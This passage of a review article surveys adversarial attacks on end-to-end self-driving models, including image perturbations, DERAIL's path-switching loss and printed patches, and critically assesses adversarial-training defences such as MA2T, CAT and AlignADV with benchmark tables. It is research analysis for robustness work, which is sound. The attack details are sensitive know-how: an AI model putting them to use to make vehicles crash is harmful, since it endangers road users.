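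Any of these errors could also lead to a collision. If the tracker misses a parked car, the planner has no query for that car and so no signal to keep clear of it. If the motion module forecasts that the car will pull away, the planner may choose a path through the space the car still occupies. In this scene, Jiang and colleagues mainly blame the false map. But the attack added noise to every module, so the scene alone can't show which errors came from the images and which from noise added later.

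They added noise in one place at a time to separate these effects. Noise in the images reduced the tracking score from 0.576 to almost zero and made every later task worse. Noise in the tracking queries harmed the later modules more than noise in the map queries did. The planner rarely recovered from errors made earlier in the model.

The choice of loss mattered as much as where the attack was applied. When the attack maximised the loss of a nearby task, it raised the forecast error by an average of 2.32 metres, compared with 0.19 metres when it maximised the planning loss. But attacks on the planning loss did more damage to the plan itself. Bad forecasts therefore don't always produce bad plans, and making one module robust may do little for the car's driving if the errors it prevents hardly affect the planner. Zhang and colleagues later used noise between modules as training data.

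### Standard attacks and bad weather

RobustE2E, also a benchmark, mainly tests UniAD and ST-P3, an earlier camera-only model that performs fewer tasks. Jiang and colleagues count four driving systems, but the other two appear only in small case studies. Neither this study nor the one by Wang and colleagues tested VAD.

The benchmark includes five standard attacks on the images: FGSM, a repeated version with momentum (MI-FGSM), and PGD with three measures of perturbation size. It also includes an attack on every module and 17 kinds of ordinary image corruption, in four groups. The table shows the planning error and collision rate on nuScenes.

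| Disturbance | UniAD error | UniAD collisions | ST-P3 error | ST-P3 collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 m | 0.00% | 1.58 m | 0.09% |
| FGSM | 2.05 m | 0.00% | 1.58 m | 0.51% |
| MI-FGSM | 2.41 m | 1.98% | 3.05 m | 0.56% |
| PGD, ℓ1 | 1.26 m | 0.39% | 1.70 m | 0.43% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 1.22 m | 0.00% | 1.56 m | 0.26% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 2.33 m | 1.14% | 3.37 m | 1.15% |
| Noise in every module | 2.68 m | 1.52% | 5.46 m | 6.67% |
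| Random noise | 1.30 m | 0.31% | 4.07 m | 4.12% |
| Blur | 1.30 m | 0.77% | 3.28 m | 1.67% |
| Weather | 1.32 m | 0.79% | 2.26 m | 0.31% |
| Digital distortion | 1.27 m | 0.24% | 2.50 m | 0.98% |

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions of PGD look weak largely because Jiang and colleagues used the same budget, 0.2, for every attack. Under the ℓ∞ limit, each pixel value can change by up to 0.2, but under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, 0.2 limits the total change across the whole image.

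Jiang and colleagues conclude that ordinary corruptions are much less dangerous than attacks. This is true of UniAD but not of ST-P3, where random noise caused a larger error and more collisions than any attack on the images. UniAD's planning error rose by 58% on average, compared with 82% for ST-P3. They conclude that UniAD is more robust because its tasks can correct each other's mistakes. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they compared only two models, which differ in much more than their number of tasks.

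In the closed-loop case study, Jiang and colleagues computed one noise pattern on nuScenes images and added it to the simulated camera images of ST-P3 driving in CARLA. Over six runs, the average driving score fell from 88.2 to 29.5 and the share of the route completed fell from 100% to 65%. In one run, the car swayed, veered left and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on. The test did not compare the attack with random noise of the same strength, which matters because ST-P3 performs so badly under random noise. A second case study used JetBot, a small robot car with a simple steering network, on a track of about six square metres. Even a very faint FGSM perturbation made it leave its lane, but JetBot ran a different kind of model, so this result is only weak evidence about UniAD.

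### Steering and speed together

A planned path determines both the car's direction and its speed, while most attacks on steering networks changed only the direction. *UniAda*, first published in 2024, changes both with a single perturbation for a whole video. For each output i, its loss is

Lᵢ = (1/β) · exp(−dᵢ · Δᵢ / β)

where Δᵢ is the change in steering or acceleration, dᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the direction the attacker wants, and β controls how sharply the loss falls. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. If steering error grows more slowly than speed error, the method gives steering more weight, and vice versa.

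On simulated videos, the same perturbation turned CILRS's steering by 29 degrees and raised its speed output by 22 km/h. On real videos, MotionTransformer's steering changed by only 3.5 degrees and its speed by 11 km/h. This network also receives optical flow, a measure of how parts of the image move between frames, which the attack left unchanged. With equal weights instead of adaptive ones, the speed error was just 1.1 km/h. Each perturbation was tested on the video it was made for, so the results don't show whether it would work on a new drive. *UniAda* also tested only networks that output controls directly, not UniAD or VAD.

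### Switching the chosen path

The attack by Bouzidi and colleagues, called DERAIL, tries to make a generative planner choose a dangerous path. Choosing the candidate with the highest score has no useful gradient, so while computing the perturbation, DERAIL replaces the choice with a weighted average of all the candidates:

τ̂ = Σ softmax(β · ℓᵥ) · τᵥ

Here τᵥ is a candidate path, ℓᵥ is its score, and β controls how strongly the average favours the best candidate. In the example with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, setting β to 1 gives weights of about 52% and 48%. The average path moves smoothly as the attack changes the scores, so PGD can compute which pixel changes help the attack. During testing, the planner chooses a path as it normally does.

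DERAIL pushes the average path in three directions at once. One part of its loss rewards driving far forward without swerving, which leads to collisions with cars ahead. Another rewards moving sideways, off the road or into the wrong lane, and the third rewards sudden braking. The attack needs full access to the planner but doesn't need to know the correct path. In the main tests, it altered only the front camera's images, using 20 steps and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

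The tests used NAVSIM, which simulates the planned path for a short time in a recorded scene. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress, comfort and distance from danger, but drops to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. The table compares DERAIL with ordinary PGD, which increases the planner's usual training loss.

| Planner | Score, no attack | Score, ordinary PGD | Score, DERAIL | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, DERAIL |
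|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 11.3% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 9.5% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 7.9% | 25.8% |

The large gap between ordinary PGD and DERAIL matters for adversarial training. In the min-max formula, the attacker maximises the same loss that the trainer minimises, but for these planners, maximising that loss is a poor way to find the worst driving. A planner trained only against ordinary PGD might look robust and still be vulnerable to DERAIL. An attack that distorted the image features as much as possible did even less than ordinary PGD, and had no effect on DiffusionDrive's score.

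### Simple defences on the input

Bouzidi and colleagues also tested three lightweight defences that process the camera images before the planner receives them: random colour changes, smoothing and random noise. The table shows how much of its score each planner lost to DERAIL, on a smaller set of drives than in the main test.

| Planner | No defence | Colour changes | Smoothing | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
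| DiffusionDrive | 57.8% | 45.9% | 33.0% | 41.2% |
| GTRS-DP | 73.8% | 71.2% | 72.7% | 65.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 65.1% | 60.3% | 62.8% | 61.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | 46.6% | 47.5% | 46.0% | 50.9% |

Smoothing helped DiffusionDrive considerably, although 27% of its plans still led to a collision. The defences did little for the GTRS planners, and random noise made GTRS-Dense slightly worse. These results probably overstate the defences' effectiveness, because the defences processed images that the attack had already perturbed. An attacker who expected smoothing could include it when computing the perturbation. The table also doesn't show how much the defences degrade normal driving.

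Bouzidi and colleagues recommend training the planner to keep a wider gap between the scores of safe and unsafe paths, or adding a fixed safety check after the planner chooses a path. They did not test either recommendation or adversarial training.

### Perturbations that are harder to see

PGD noise can be visible as a grainy pattern. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, hide the perturbation with an image generator. The generator turns a camera image into a compact code z and can rebuild the image by moving that code along a direction u. The attack changes both:

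z_adv = (z + δ_z) − (u + δ_u)

It then decodes z_adv into an image. Over 50 steps, it adjusts δ_z and δ_u so that the driving model's internal features for this image differ as much as possible from its features for the original, with extra weight on the road and on areas the model attends to. The result looks more natural because the generator tends to produce realistic images.

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on TransFuser, which combines a camera with LiDAR, and SimLingo, a vision-language-action model. Making the attack less visible than PGD also made it weaker. In common traffic situations, it succeeded on 88% of TransFuser's images, compared with 92% for PGD. In complex situations, it succeeded on 69%, compared with 85% for PGD.

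In closed-loop tests on ten routes, attacking every tenth frame cut SimLingo's average route completion from 100% to 17%, and the car had 1.5 collisions per route. Attacking only some of the frames was enough because each mistake changed what the car saw next. Route completion alone can be misleading. An attack that altered the image's colours cut it to 0%, but the car stood still and hit nothing.

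### Which attacks could happen on a road

An attacker would need to run software on the car's computer to add noise to UniAD's tracking queries, and someone with that much control might be able to change the steering command directly. Attacks on every module are therefore more useful for finding weak points or producing training data than for modeling likely threats.

Most of the image attacks need digital access too, because they change exact pixel values between the camera and the model. Computing a new perturbation for each frame is also far too slow for live driving. DERAIL takes one to two seconds per frame, and the method of Zeng and colleagues takes almost seven. A perturbation computed in advance avoids this delay. When Bouzidi and colleagues applied the same one to every frame, DiffusionDrive lost 42% of its score, compared with 58% with new perturbations, and GTRS-DP lost slightly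 more than it did with new ones. The attacker would still have to get the pattern into the camera feed. Electromagnetic signals aimed at a camera's circuits can distort images without access to the software, but they produce coloured stripes rather than a precise pattern.

A printed patch is more practical. Bouzidi and colleagues simulated one on the back of a nearby car, half as wide and half as tall as the car appears in the image. Averaged over all the drives, it raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% and GTRS-Aug's from 2.6% to 9.1%. The other two planners' rates rose by only one to two percentage points. A patch with random colours hardly affected any of them. The test favoured the attacker, since each patch was optimised on the same drive used to test it. The researchers did not print a patch and film it on a road.

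Most of these attacks also require the model's parameters, which a carmaker can keep secret. DERAIL perturbations had almost no effect when transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, which use different image resolutions and networks. Zeng and colleagues' attack uses the gradients of the target's transformer, although they present it as close to black-box because it requires knowing only that the target contains one. Its success rate fell to 13% when they made perturbations on SimLingo and tested them on TransFuser. In the other direction it was 47%, slightly below ordinary PGD. Fog, rain, blur and sensor noise, which occur without an attacker, were as harmful to ST-P3 as many of the deliberate attacks.

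## 2024: Adversarial training applied to every module of an end-to-end model

In September 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training (MA2T), which they present as the first adversarial training for end-to-end driving models. It trains a planning-oriented model with noise added to the inputs of five modules, while the surrounding traffic behaves normally. MA2T made UniAD's plans considerably better under attack and somewhat worse without one. The results for VAD contradict each other and give little reason to think the method helped.

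No corrected version of the paper seems to have been published. The page for Aishan Liu, the corresponding author, in the computer-science bibliography dblp runs into 2026 and lists MA2T only as a preprint. The publication list on first author Zhang's website, which has news up to July 2025, omits the paper.

### Two difficulties

Ordinary adversarial training assumes one network with one loss. In a planning-oriented model, each module has its own loss, so noise that causes large tracking errors may barely change the plan. Hardening each module separately could therefore use much of the training to reduce errors that don't affect how the car drives.

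The modules also contribute unequally to the model's overall robustness. If every loss keeps the same weight, training may keep improving a module that is already robust while another falls behind. MA2T addresses the differing objectives with module-wise noise injection and the unequal contributions with dynamic weight accumulation adaptation.

### Noise guided by the total loss

MA2T adds a separate perturbation, δ₁ to δ₅, at each of the five module inputs. The attack looks for the combination that does most damage to the model as a whole:

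max over δ₁, …, δ₅ of L_total

where L_total combines the losses of all the modules. The model then learns to produce the correct outputs despite the noise. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for all five perturbations, so attacking five places takes little more computation than attacking the images alone.

The loss that an attack maximizes affects which errors the model is trained on. Suppose one noise pattern in the tracking queries raises the tracking loss by 1.0 and leaves the other losses unchanged, while a second raises the tracking loss by 0.6 and the motion and planning losses by 0.3 each. An attack that maximizes only the tracking loss would use the first pattern, but one that maximizes the total loss would use the second, which adds 1.2. The later modules would then be trained on errors that spread from the tracker.

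But a pattern that raises the total loss more can harm the plan less. MA2T would choose the second pattern over a third that raised only the planning loss, by 0.9, although the third would harm the plan three times as much. This is a concern for UniAD because, in the RobustE2E benchmark, attacks aimed at the planning loss damaged the plan more than attacks aimed at other tasks. MA2T may therefore leave out some of the noise that is most dangerous for the car.

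Wang and colleagues had already attacked UniAD by adding noise at five points in the model. In training, such noise can simulate the mistakes of earlier modules, but whether it helps depends on how closely it resembles those mistakes.

### Weighting the modules

After the attack, MA2T updates the model on a weighted sum of the module losses:

w₁ · L₁ + w₂ · L₂ + … + w₅ · L₅

Each module's weight starts at 1. During training, the method compares the module's loss at successive stages and uses the ratio to calculate a new weight, carrying earlier changes forward. A constant, r, affects how much the ratio changes the weight.

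If three modules have loss ratios of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and r is 0.2, one update changes their weights from 1 each to about 0.35, 0.71 and 1.94. The weights still add up to 3, but the third module now counts about five and a half times as much as the first. If the ratio is the new loss divided by the old one, the first module's loss has fallen by 10% and the third's hasn't fallen, so the update shifts training effort towards the module that is lagging.

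The paper's equation and its step-by-step algorithm write this ratio in opposite ways. With the old loss divided by the new one, a ratio of 0.90 means the loss has risen by about 11%, and the same update gives that module the smallest weight. Dividing the new loss by the old one helps lagging modules catch up, while dividing the old by the new puts more weight on modules that are already improving. Anyone reimplementing MA2T would have to guess which version produced the results.

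The choice may have made little difference in practice, because the reported weights run only from 0.981 to 1.023, which is nearly the same as no weighting. In the worked example, loss ratios five percentage points apart produced weights that differed by a factor of two or more. The largest reported weight is only about 4% above the smallest, and for a single update to give weights that close, the ratios would have to agree to within roughly 0.3 percentage points. Either the module losses changed by almost the same proportion, or the code varies the weights less than the printed formula would.

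The ablation, which changes parts of the method to measure what each contributes, can't show how much of MA2T's improvement for UniAD under PGD came from the weights. Its comparison of weighting schemes starts from a planning error of 1.23 metres, where the main results give 1.72. The 0.49-metre difference is more than two-thirds of that improvement.

### Set-up and cost

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on nuScenes for 3 or 10 epochs, using eight Nvidia A800 graphics processors. One UniAD epoch took about a day, so three epochs come to about 24 processor-days and ten would come to about 80. By comparison, Lu and Radha ran all their LiDAR detector experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

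### How large is a budget of 0.2?

The attacks use a budget of 0.2, but the paper doesn't state the pixel scale, which is needed to interpret the results. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.2 equals 51 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. That is more than six times the budget of 8 that Wang and colleagues used for their image attacks, and people would easily see it. If values run from 0 to 255, 0.2 is less than one brightness step, and an ordinary image file couldn't store it. Many image networks standardise their inputs so that one unit is about 58 steps, which would make the budget about 12 steps.

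A second problem concerns the attacks that limit the total change across an image. A nuScenes image has 1,600 × 900 = 1,440,000 pixels. Counting one value per pixel, a change of ε everywhere adds up to

ε · n = 0.2 × 1,440,000 = 288,000

in absolute terms, which is the matching ℓ1 budget. The overall length of the same change, the matching ℓ2 budget, is

ε · √n = 0.2 × 1,200 = 240

Scaling the budgets this way is sensible, and it avoids the problem with RobustE2E's ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. But the MA2T paper gives 240 for ℓ1 and 288,000 for ℓ2, which appear to be swapped.

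If only the text is wrong, the results are unaffected. If the code used the printed values, the ℓ1 attack could change each pixel by less than 0.0002 on average, and robustness to such a small change would mean very little. The ℓ2 attack could change every pixel by 240, which is nearly the full range on the 0–255 scale and far beyond it on the others, and no model could be expected to withstand that.

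### Results for UniAD

The clearest evidence for MA2T comes from UniAD under PGD. The table shows the planning error.

| UniAD | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.08 m | 2.43 m |
| MA2T | 1.28 m | 1.72 m |

Without MA2T, the attack added 1.35 metres to the error. MA2T reduced the error under attack by 0.71 metres, or 29%, which is a little over half of what the attack had added. It also raised the error on clean images by 0.20 metres, or 19%. By comparison, RobustTraj raised AgentFormer's clean forecast error by 3%, and plain adversarial training of the same predictor raised it by 35%.

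Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the car is attacked. If an attacker disturbs a share p of the driving, MA2T lowers the average planning error only when

0.71 · p > 0.20 · (1 − p)

This requires p to be above about 22%. An average weights every extra metre of error equally, so a rare attack that would cause a crash could justify the training at a much lower p. But if a car is almost never attacked, MA2T typically makes its plan slightly worse.

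Against FGSM, a simpler form of adversarial training gave UniAD a lower planning error than MA2T did, so the abstract's claim that MA2T beats other defences by 5 to 10% doesn't hold for that comparison. FGSM is a weak attack, so this result matters less than a similar one under PGD would, but it suggests that MA2T's added complexity isn't always needed.

### Results for VAD

After training with MA2T, VAD's planning error was 1.08 metres on clean images and 0.89 metres under attack. A successful attack should not reduce the error, since the worst case within the attack budget can't be better than the clean case when the attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

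The figures could be genuine if the attack, which maximises the total loss, raised VAD's mapping and motion-prediction losses but moved the plan closer to the human driver's path. In that case the attack didn't test the planner, and the 0.89 metres are no evidence that the planner is robust. VAD may also have adapted so closely to noisy inputs that it performed worse on clean ones, which was also a possible explanation for the LiDAR detectors that scored higher under attack after adversarial training. A copying error is possible too, since the original UniAD has the same clean error of 1.08 metres.

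The results were even stranger for transferred attacks, which used perturbations generated on models without the defence. The defended VAD's error under these attacks was 0.72 to 0.73 metres, about a third lower than on clean images.

The text gives an improvement of 0.58 metres for VAD, but the largest improvement over the untreated model in the main results table is 0.11 metres. Under the attack that left the treated VAD with an error of 0.89 metres, the untreated model's error was therefore at most about 1.00 metres, which is lower than the treated model's error with no attack.

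Conventional adversarial training did even worse. It left VAD with a higher error on clean images than the untreated model had under most of the attacks. A defence that damages the model this much is easy to beat, so MA2T's results on VAD are better judged against the model with no adversarial training.

### Adaptive attacks and the CARLA test

Zhang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Many defences fail such tests because they depend on the attacker not knowing something, such as whether a denoiser is switched on. MA2T doesn't depend on secrecy, because it produces an ordinary model with new parameters, and a white-box attacker can compute its gradients as before. An attack with a different goal would be a more demanding test. For the generative planners that Bouzidi and colleagues studied, an attack designed to produce dangerous paths did far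 more damage than PGD on the usual training loss. A model trained against noise that raises the total loss could likewise be more vulnerable to attacks designed to produce dangerous paths than to attacks on that loss.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA and report that the trained models performed better under natural image corruption. However, the driving score for the defended VAD is 35.39 in the results table and 26.87, or 24% lower, in the text. Driving scores on long CARLA routes also vary a lot from run to run. The test may support a benefit in closed-loop driving, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how large that benefit is.

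## 2018–2026: Training against adversarial traffic

In the second kind of adversarial training, the adversary is another road user, usually a car on course for a collision. Driving policies trained against such cars in a lightweight simulator crashed about a third less often than policies trained only in recorded traffic. Their input was simple simulated measurements rather than camera images. Camera-based models such as UniAD and VAD need realistic images of every dangerous scene, which are hard to produce. Training these models on a fixed set of such scenes cut their collisions in dangerous traffic by about a tenth.

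### Early opponents

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) were the first to study adversarial reinforcement learning for driving, according to Zhang and colleagues, who developed CAT. In this approach, the opponent also learns, earning reward for making the driving policy fail, so it adapts as the policy improves. Ma and colleagues studied a single traffic scenario. Wachi (2019) trained other vehicles to compete with the driver.

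KING, by Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), uses gradients to find changes to the other cars' paths that make a collision more likely, much as PGD finds harmful changes to pixels. It has to simulate the driving policy and differentiate through a model of the vehicles' motion. Zhang and colleagues object that a policy trained by trial and error may not provide the access KING needs. They also describe KING's scenes as a fixed set made before training, which a policy may overfit without learning to handle other dangers.

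### How CAT chooses a dangerous path

CAT makes a new dangerous scene for the current policy in each training episode. In its max-min problem, the reward at each time step is

R = d − η · c

where d is progress towards the destination, c is 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the penalty. An episode ends at the first crash, so a crash costs the car both the penalty and any further progress. For a policy that always heads for its destination, the traffic therefore does most harm by causing a collision. The adversary's task becomes a search for a plausible path that will probably lead to one.

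CAT splits the probability of such a path into three factors:

P(other car's path | X) · P(own car's path | other car's path, X) · P(collision | both paths)

Here X is the map and the first second of recorded traffic. The first factor, the traffic prior, is high for paths that real drivers often take. The second is the trained car's likely response, and the third is the chance that the two paths lead to a crash.

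CAT estimates the first factor with DenseTNT, a trajectory predictor trained on ordinary traffic. DenseTNT generates 32 candidate paths for the next eight seconds and assigns each a probability. The adversary stays plausible because CAT can only choose from these paths.

For the second factor, CAT stores the policy's last five drives through the same scene and weights each by how likely the policy was to choose those actions. A predictor trained on human driving would be a poor guide here, since a half-trained policy doesn't drive like a person. For the third factor, CAT compares every candidate with every stored drive, which makes 160 pairs, and checks whether the two cars would overlap. A pair whose cars first overlap at time step k counts as 0.99ᵏ, and a pair whose cars never overlap counts as zero. Later collisions count for less because the prediction becomes less certain.

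Suppose candidate A has a probability of 10% and hits the trained car at step 30 in four of the five stored drives. Candidate B has a probability of 30% but hits it in only one drive, at step 50. If the five drives have equal weight, the scores are

A: 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.059

B: 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.036

CAT chooses path A, although an ordinary driver would be three times as likely to take path B. The simulator then replays the scene with the other car on path A, and the policy drives through it and learns from the result. CAT stores the new drive for next time, so the adversary adapts to the policy as it trains.

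The method simplifies the attack by using only one attacking vehicle, which Zhang and colleagues justify by noting that most accidents involve two road users. It also fixes that vehicle's path before the episode starts, so the vehicle can't react when the policy brakes or swerves.

### Speed and results

An adaptive adversary has to be fast because training takes thousands of episodes. Zhang and colleagues compared CAT with two other generators on 100 test scenes. One was M2I, a model that predicts how interacting vehicles will move, which they adapted to generate attacks. The other was STRIVE, which searches the internal codes of a learned traffic model for dangerous behaviour. The table shows how often each generator caused a crash with three kinds of driver: a replay of the human's recorded path, a simple rule-based driver and a pretrained policy.

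| Traffic | Replay | Rule-based driver | Pretrained policy | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0% | 34% | 14% | – |
| M2I | 47% | 41% | 19% | 0.4 s |
| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% | 153.1 s |
| CAT, one stored drive | 91% | 71% | 62% | 0.7 s |
| CAT, five stored drives | 91% | 86% | 69% | 3.3 s |

CAT caused slightly more crashes than STRIVE, and generating scenes for 10,000 training episodes would take about nine hours with CAT, compared with almost 18 days with STRIVE. The rule-based driver crashed in a third of the scenes even without an adversary, probably because the recorded cars couldn't react to it.

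Zhang and colleagues then trained policies from scratch on 400 scenes, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm TD3, and tested them on the other 100. Besides recorded traffic and CAT, they tried simple rule-based attacks and a fixed set of CAT attacks aimed at the human driver's recorded path.

| Training traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, recorded | Route completed, adversarial |
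|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
| CAT, fixed set | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 63.5% |
| CAT, adaptive | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% | 67.6% |

Adaptive training cut crashes by about a third in both ordinary and adversarial traffic, with almost no loss of progress in ordinary scenes. Training on the fixed set cut crashes in adversarial traffic by less than half as much. By contrast, adversarial training on altered images usually made models worse on unaltered ones. One reason may be that dangerous cut-ins happen in real traffic, so learning to handle them also helps in ordinary driving.

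The adversarial test used CAT as the attacker, so it measured protection only against the kind of attack the policy had trained on. It included no adversarial pedestrians or cyclists. Even the best policy crashed in more than one in eight ordinary scenes, far too often for a usable car.

CAT's full title includes the phrase "safe end-to-end driving", and the paper defines end-to-end driving as turning raw sensor data into control commands. In the experiments, however, the policy received simulated 2D LiDAR readings of the distances to nearby cars, road edges and lane lines, along with its own speed, heading and steering, and directions to its destination. It never had to recognise a car in an image, so whether CAT counts as end-to-end training depends on how strictly one uses the term.

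### Starting from the collision

CAT looks for a crash among predicted paths and may not find one. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts with the crash and works backwards. It picks a moment on the trained car's path, places a new vehicle in contact with the car at a random angle and chooses a speed for that vehicle. A transformer trained to predict traffic both forwards and backwards in time then reconstructs how the new vehicle got there.

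At each half-second step, the transformer picks one of 1,089 combinations of acceleration and turning rate (33 values of each), and a simple model of vehicle motion runs in reverse to give the car's previous position. Rules then reject trajectories in which the car barely moves or turns too sharply. This method can produce many different crashes from one recorded scene, whereas the older generators in the comparison produced nearly the same crash each time.

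Adv-BMT is designed to produce a collision almost always, and it did so in all 500 scenes tested. CAT succeeded in 47%, STRIVE in 53%, and SEAL, a later generator that builds on CAT, in 58%. But Adv-BMT's attackers also hit other traffic in 39% of scenes, compared with 27% for CAT, which makes some of the accidents less believable. Adv-BMT took about one second per scene, compared with 9.5 seconds for STRIVE in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues measured a time 16 times as long for STRIVE, so its disadvantage in speed depends heavily on the set-up.

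Liu and colleagues tried a fixed training set, with attacks on the human driver's recorded path, and an adaptive one, with attacks on the policy's recent drives. They trained each policy for a million steps and repeated the training with eight random seeds. The table shows collision rates on 100 recorded scenes and on the same scenes with Adv-BMT attackers.

| Generator | Fixed set, recorded | Fixed set, adversarial | Adaptive, recorded | Adaptive, adversarial |
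|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 30% | – | – |
| CAT | 14% | 29% | 10% | 22% |
| STRIVE | 13% | 29% | – | – |
| SEAL | 12% | 31% | – | – |
| Adv-BMT | 11% | 25% | 9% | 22% |

When the set of training attacks was fixed, only training on Adv-BMT's attacks clearly reduced collisions in adversarial traffic. Adv-BMT probably had an advantage because it also generated the test attacks. When the adversary adapted during training, the policy trained with CAT did just as well, even though it had never trained on Adv-BMT's attacks. Liu and colleagues call the gain from adapting slight, but for CAT it was much larger than the gain from adding a fixed set, which agrees with the earlier CAT results.

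### Adjusting the aggression

Training against the most aggressive adversary doesn't always produce the best driving policy. In the CAT experiments, training against rule-based attacks reduced crashes, but it also lowered the share of its route that the car completed in ordinary traffic from 73% to 62%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower completion rate to attacks that don't resemble real driving, which made the policy too cautious.

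Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, present SAGE, a generator whose aggression can vary without retraining. It begins with a predictor of ordinary traffic and tunes two copies of it, one mainly for causing danger and the other mainly for realism. The tuning uses pairs of candidate paths, a better one τ₁ and a worse one τ₂. A path that stays on the road always beats one that doesn't, and among valid paths the one with the higher mix of danger and realism wins. The loss for each pair is

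−log σ( β · log [G(τ₁) / G₀(τ₁)] − β · log [G(τ₂) / G₀(τ₂)] )

where G is the probability that the tuned generator gives a path, G₀ is the probability from the original predictor, β sets the strength of the preference and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when tuning makes the better path more likely and the worse one less likely. The method comes from language models, where the pairs are usually better and worse answers to a question.

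SAGE then mixes the parameters of the two copies:

θ = (1 − λ) · θ_realistic + λ · θ_aggressive

SAGE generates the most realistic traffic it can when λ is 0 and the most dangerous when λ is 1. It is adaptive because it chooses attacks against the latest version of the policy during training. It raises both λ and the share of episodes with an adversary gradually, so that the policy doesn't forget how to drive normally. Nie and colleagues report that this produced better driving policies than earlier generators did.

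### Why unavoidable crashes teach only caution

Even when the other driver behaves realistically, the car being trained may be unable to avoid a crash. For example, a car in the next lane may swerve into it, leaving no time to respond. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that such scenes damage training. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the rewards for different actions. If braking, steering away and driving on all end in the same crash, their rewards are about the same, and the policy can't learn which action is best.

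It can still learn to avoid places where such crashes happen. Suppose that crossing a junction earns 10 points, a crash on the way costs 20, and waiting outside earns nothing. If 10% of crossings end in a crash, the average reward for crossing is

10 − 0.10 × 20 = 8

and the car should cross. If an adversary makes a crash unavoidable in 60% of crossings, the average is

10 − 0.60 × 20 = −2

and a car that waits forever does better. If the car could prevent the same crashes by braking in time, the best policy would be to brake and then cross. That is the skill the training is supposed to teach.

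Mei and colleagues call a scene solvable if at least one driving policy could get through it safely. Nobody can check every policy, so their method, AlignADV, uses a single rule-based expert that is given the exact future path of every other vehicle. The expert brakes when it predicts a collision from the front or side, and it accelerates away from a car approaching fast from behind if the road ahead is clear. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.

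The expert has information about the future, so it may solve scenes that no real driver could. It may also reject scenes in which a quick swerve would have worked, because it has no emergency steering manoeuvre.

Mei and colleagues then tuned DenseTNT, the predictor that CAT uses, to prefer solvable paths over unsolvable ones, using the same kind of preference loss as SAGE. The number of unsolvable scenarios fell from 606 to 20. The percentages in the paper imply a total of 15,360, which is 32 candidates for each of its 480 scenes, so only about 4% were unsolvable before tuning. That may understate the problem, because CAT picks the candidates most likely to cause a crash. The remaining scenes were still dangerous, with the cars on average 0.58 seconds from a collision at the closest moment, the same as before tuning.

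### Matching scenes to the policy's ability

A scene that is useful early in training may become too easy later, so AlignADV predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene and picks difficult scenes more often. Driving through every scene to measure this would take too long, so AlignADV uses a faster method to predict it.

The method first records the steering and acceleration values the policy would choose in each of 149 standard situations. These 298 numbers form a "behavioural fingerprint". A separate network combines the fingerprint with the policy's intended actions in states from earlier drives through a scene, and with estimates of how well those actions would turn out. It outputs a probability of success, p. The chance of choosing the scene for training is proportional to 1 − p. For three scenes with success probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the chances of selection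 would be about 7%, 33% and 60%.

This rule makes the solvability check more important. A scene that no policy could survive would have a success probability near zero, and the sampler would choose it more often than any other.

AlignADV updates its predictions every 25,000 steps. The share of episodes with a newly generated adversary rises from zero at the start of training to 90% halfway through. Like CAT, the method also uses the policy's recent drives to choose the attack, so both the attack and the choice of scene adapt to the policy. The success predictor is correct about 73% of the time. In the 10% of scenes with the highest predicted chance of failure, the policy fails 88.5% of the time.

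The next table compares the methods on 98 test scenes. The last column gives the number of training steps a policy needed before its crash rate in ordinary traffic fell below 16%.

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, recorded | Route completed, adversarial | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% | 65.8% | not reached |
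| CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% | 67.7% | 950,002 |
| Solvable attacks | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 692,842 |
| Solvable attacks, matched to ability | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% | 71.7% | 564,274 |

The policies trained on solvable attacks crashed less and also got further, which fits the argument that unavoidable crashes make a policy too cautious. But the evidence that solvability alone helps is fairly weak, because it lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by 1.2 percentage points, while repeated training runs varied by about 2.6 points. The full method did clearly better than CAT in ordinary traffic, with 26% fewer crashes. Ordering the scenes by a preset measure of difficulty gave no such benefit, which suggests that matching difficulty to the policy's current ability matters.

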